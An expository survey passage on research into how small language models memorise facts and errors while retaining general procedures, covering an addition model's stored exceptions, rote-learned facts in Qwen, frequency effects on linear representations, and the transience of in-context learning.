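Du and colleagues examined how their small addition model stored wrong answers from its training data while still adding new numbers correctly. One was 3536 + 4028 = 6108, where the correct sum is 7564. Before the model memorised this error, the neuron that later mattered most for it responded strongly to all sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards the neuron had much the same pattern, except that its response to this problem had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. Du and colleagues call this an outlier heuristic, because the model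 keeps its general pattern and stores an exception to it.

They then put the earlier responses back into the higher layers of the finished model. The model lost most of its ability to produce the memorised errors but answered new sums as well as before.

A second task shows that stored answers can depend on general reasoning even when a model could memorise them without it. Du and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, with roughly 6 million parameters outside its token tables, on facts about invented people and questions such as who the crush of Adam's mentor is. A model has to identify the mentor to answer a new question, but it could memorise a wrong answer directly from the question's words. Erasing information about the mentor from the activations made the model less likely to give the memorised wrong answers, though the effect on new questions was larger. The circuit for memorised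 answers contained almost all of the circuit for general ones.

This helps explain why memorising a few errors did not destroy the general procedure. The models were small, each did one task, and most of their training answers were correct, so larger models may behave differently. But *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization During Memorization* also reports that networks trained on shuffled labels retain better generalisation in their internal representations than their answers show.

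Du and colleagues chose the sums with wrong answers at random, so their digits were no rarer than those in the other sums. Comparing accuracy with digit frequency would therefore not have revealed that the model had stored 2,000 exceptions.

### Memorised facts in new wordings

In the addition example, the model had a rule before it stored exceptions. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* learned in the opposite order. It first memorised facts, such as who somebody's mother is, with a meaningless token between the two names, and then trained on half of them in one ordinary wording. Its accuracy on questions in ordinary wording was 36% after 20 passes of memorisation and 76% after one pass of the second stage.

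For facts left out of this second stage, the average probability of the correct name rose from 0.18 to 0.79 with the wording the model had been trained on, and from 0 to 0.17 with other wordings. The model did not produce the stored names more often in response to unrelated questions, so it had learned more than to repeat a name whenever its partner appeared. It also became able to recall the facts in Spanish, German, Japanese and Chinese, though with lower probabilities than in English.

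For facts about authors, 3 passes of memorisation led to 35% accuracy with new wordings, 6 passes to 89%, and 10 or 20 passes to 98%. Even when the second stage used only one fact in one wording, accuracy with new wordings reached about 75%.

The second stage brought the representation of the meaningless token closer to those of the ordinary questions. The general part is therefore the link between a question's wording and a relation, which the model could build quickly because it already handled English well. The names were still memorised, although comparing facts repeated 10 times with facts repeated 20 times would show no frequency effect.

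Allen-Zhu and Li's models, by contrast, could hardly use facts from biographies with one fixed wording. Their models learned from biographies alone, whereas Qwen started with broad pretraining. In the Qwen experiment, each name also came directly after the other name and the relation token, so the model had no other text to tie it to. Either difference could explain the results.

### How frequency affects representations

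In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo and colleagues examined how the frequency of a fact in the training data affects how a model stores it. They studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital, in models including the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. A model represents a relation linearly if one fixed operation, multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant, turns the representation of France into that of Paris, Peru into Lima, and so on.

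Throughout pretraining, linear representations were strongest for relations whose subjects and objects often occurred together in the training text. They were also strongest for relations on which the model answered well when the prompt included a few examples.

A fixed operation that maps every country to its capital is a general procedure, although the model still has to store information about each capital somewhere. If such operations form only after the model has been trained on enough pairs, a frequency effect may reflect how well the model has learned the operation as well as how many separate facts it has stored. However, the evidence is a correlation, and relations with high counts may differ in other ways that make them easier to represent.

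A model has little stored information about rare tokens, so it has to rely on the surrounding text. In-context learning is the use of examples or clues in the prompt without any change to the parameters. It can be purely structural, which means it works even with a token that did not appear in training. Language models briefly show this structural ability early in pretraining, then lose it. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* describes a related change in transformers trained on artificial data, where both the context and stored information led to the right answer. The models first used the context, then came to rely on stored information while their training loss continued to fall.

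Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott tested new tokens in another invented language, where words in category M always come before words in category N. They created artificial tokens whose representations lay between those of real tokens. Early in training, a transformer with about 800,000 parameters treated an artificial token close to the M words as an M word and predicted an N word next. After very long training, it no longer did so, even for a token at the exact centre of the M words, although it still gave fairly high probabilities to N words after real M words. Testing only real words would therefore have missed most of this loss of generalisation.

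Researchers can counteract the loss of structural learning by repeatedly resetting the table of token representations during training. The model then can't depend on stored information about each token and has to keep using the context. Researchers have used a modified version of this method to train models that can both use stored information about familiar tokens and work out unfamiliar ones from the surrounding sentences.
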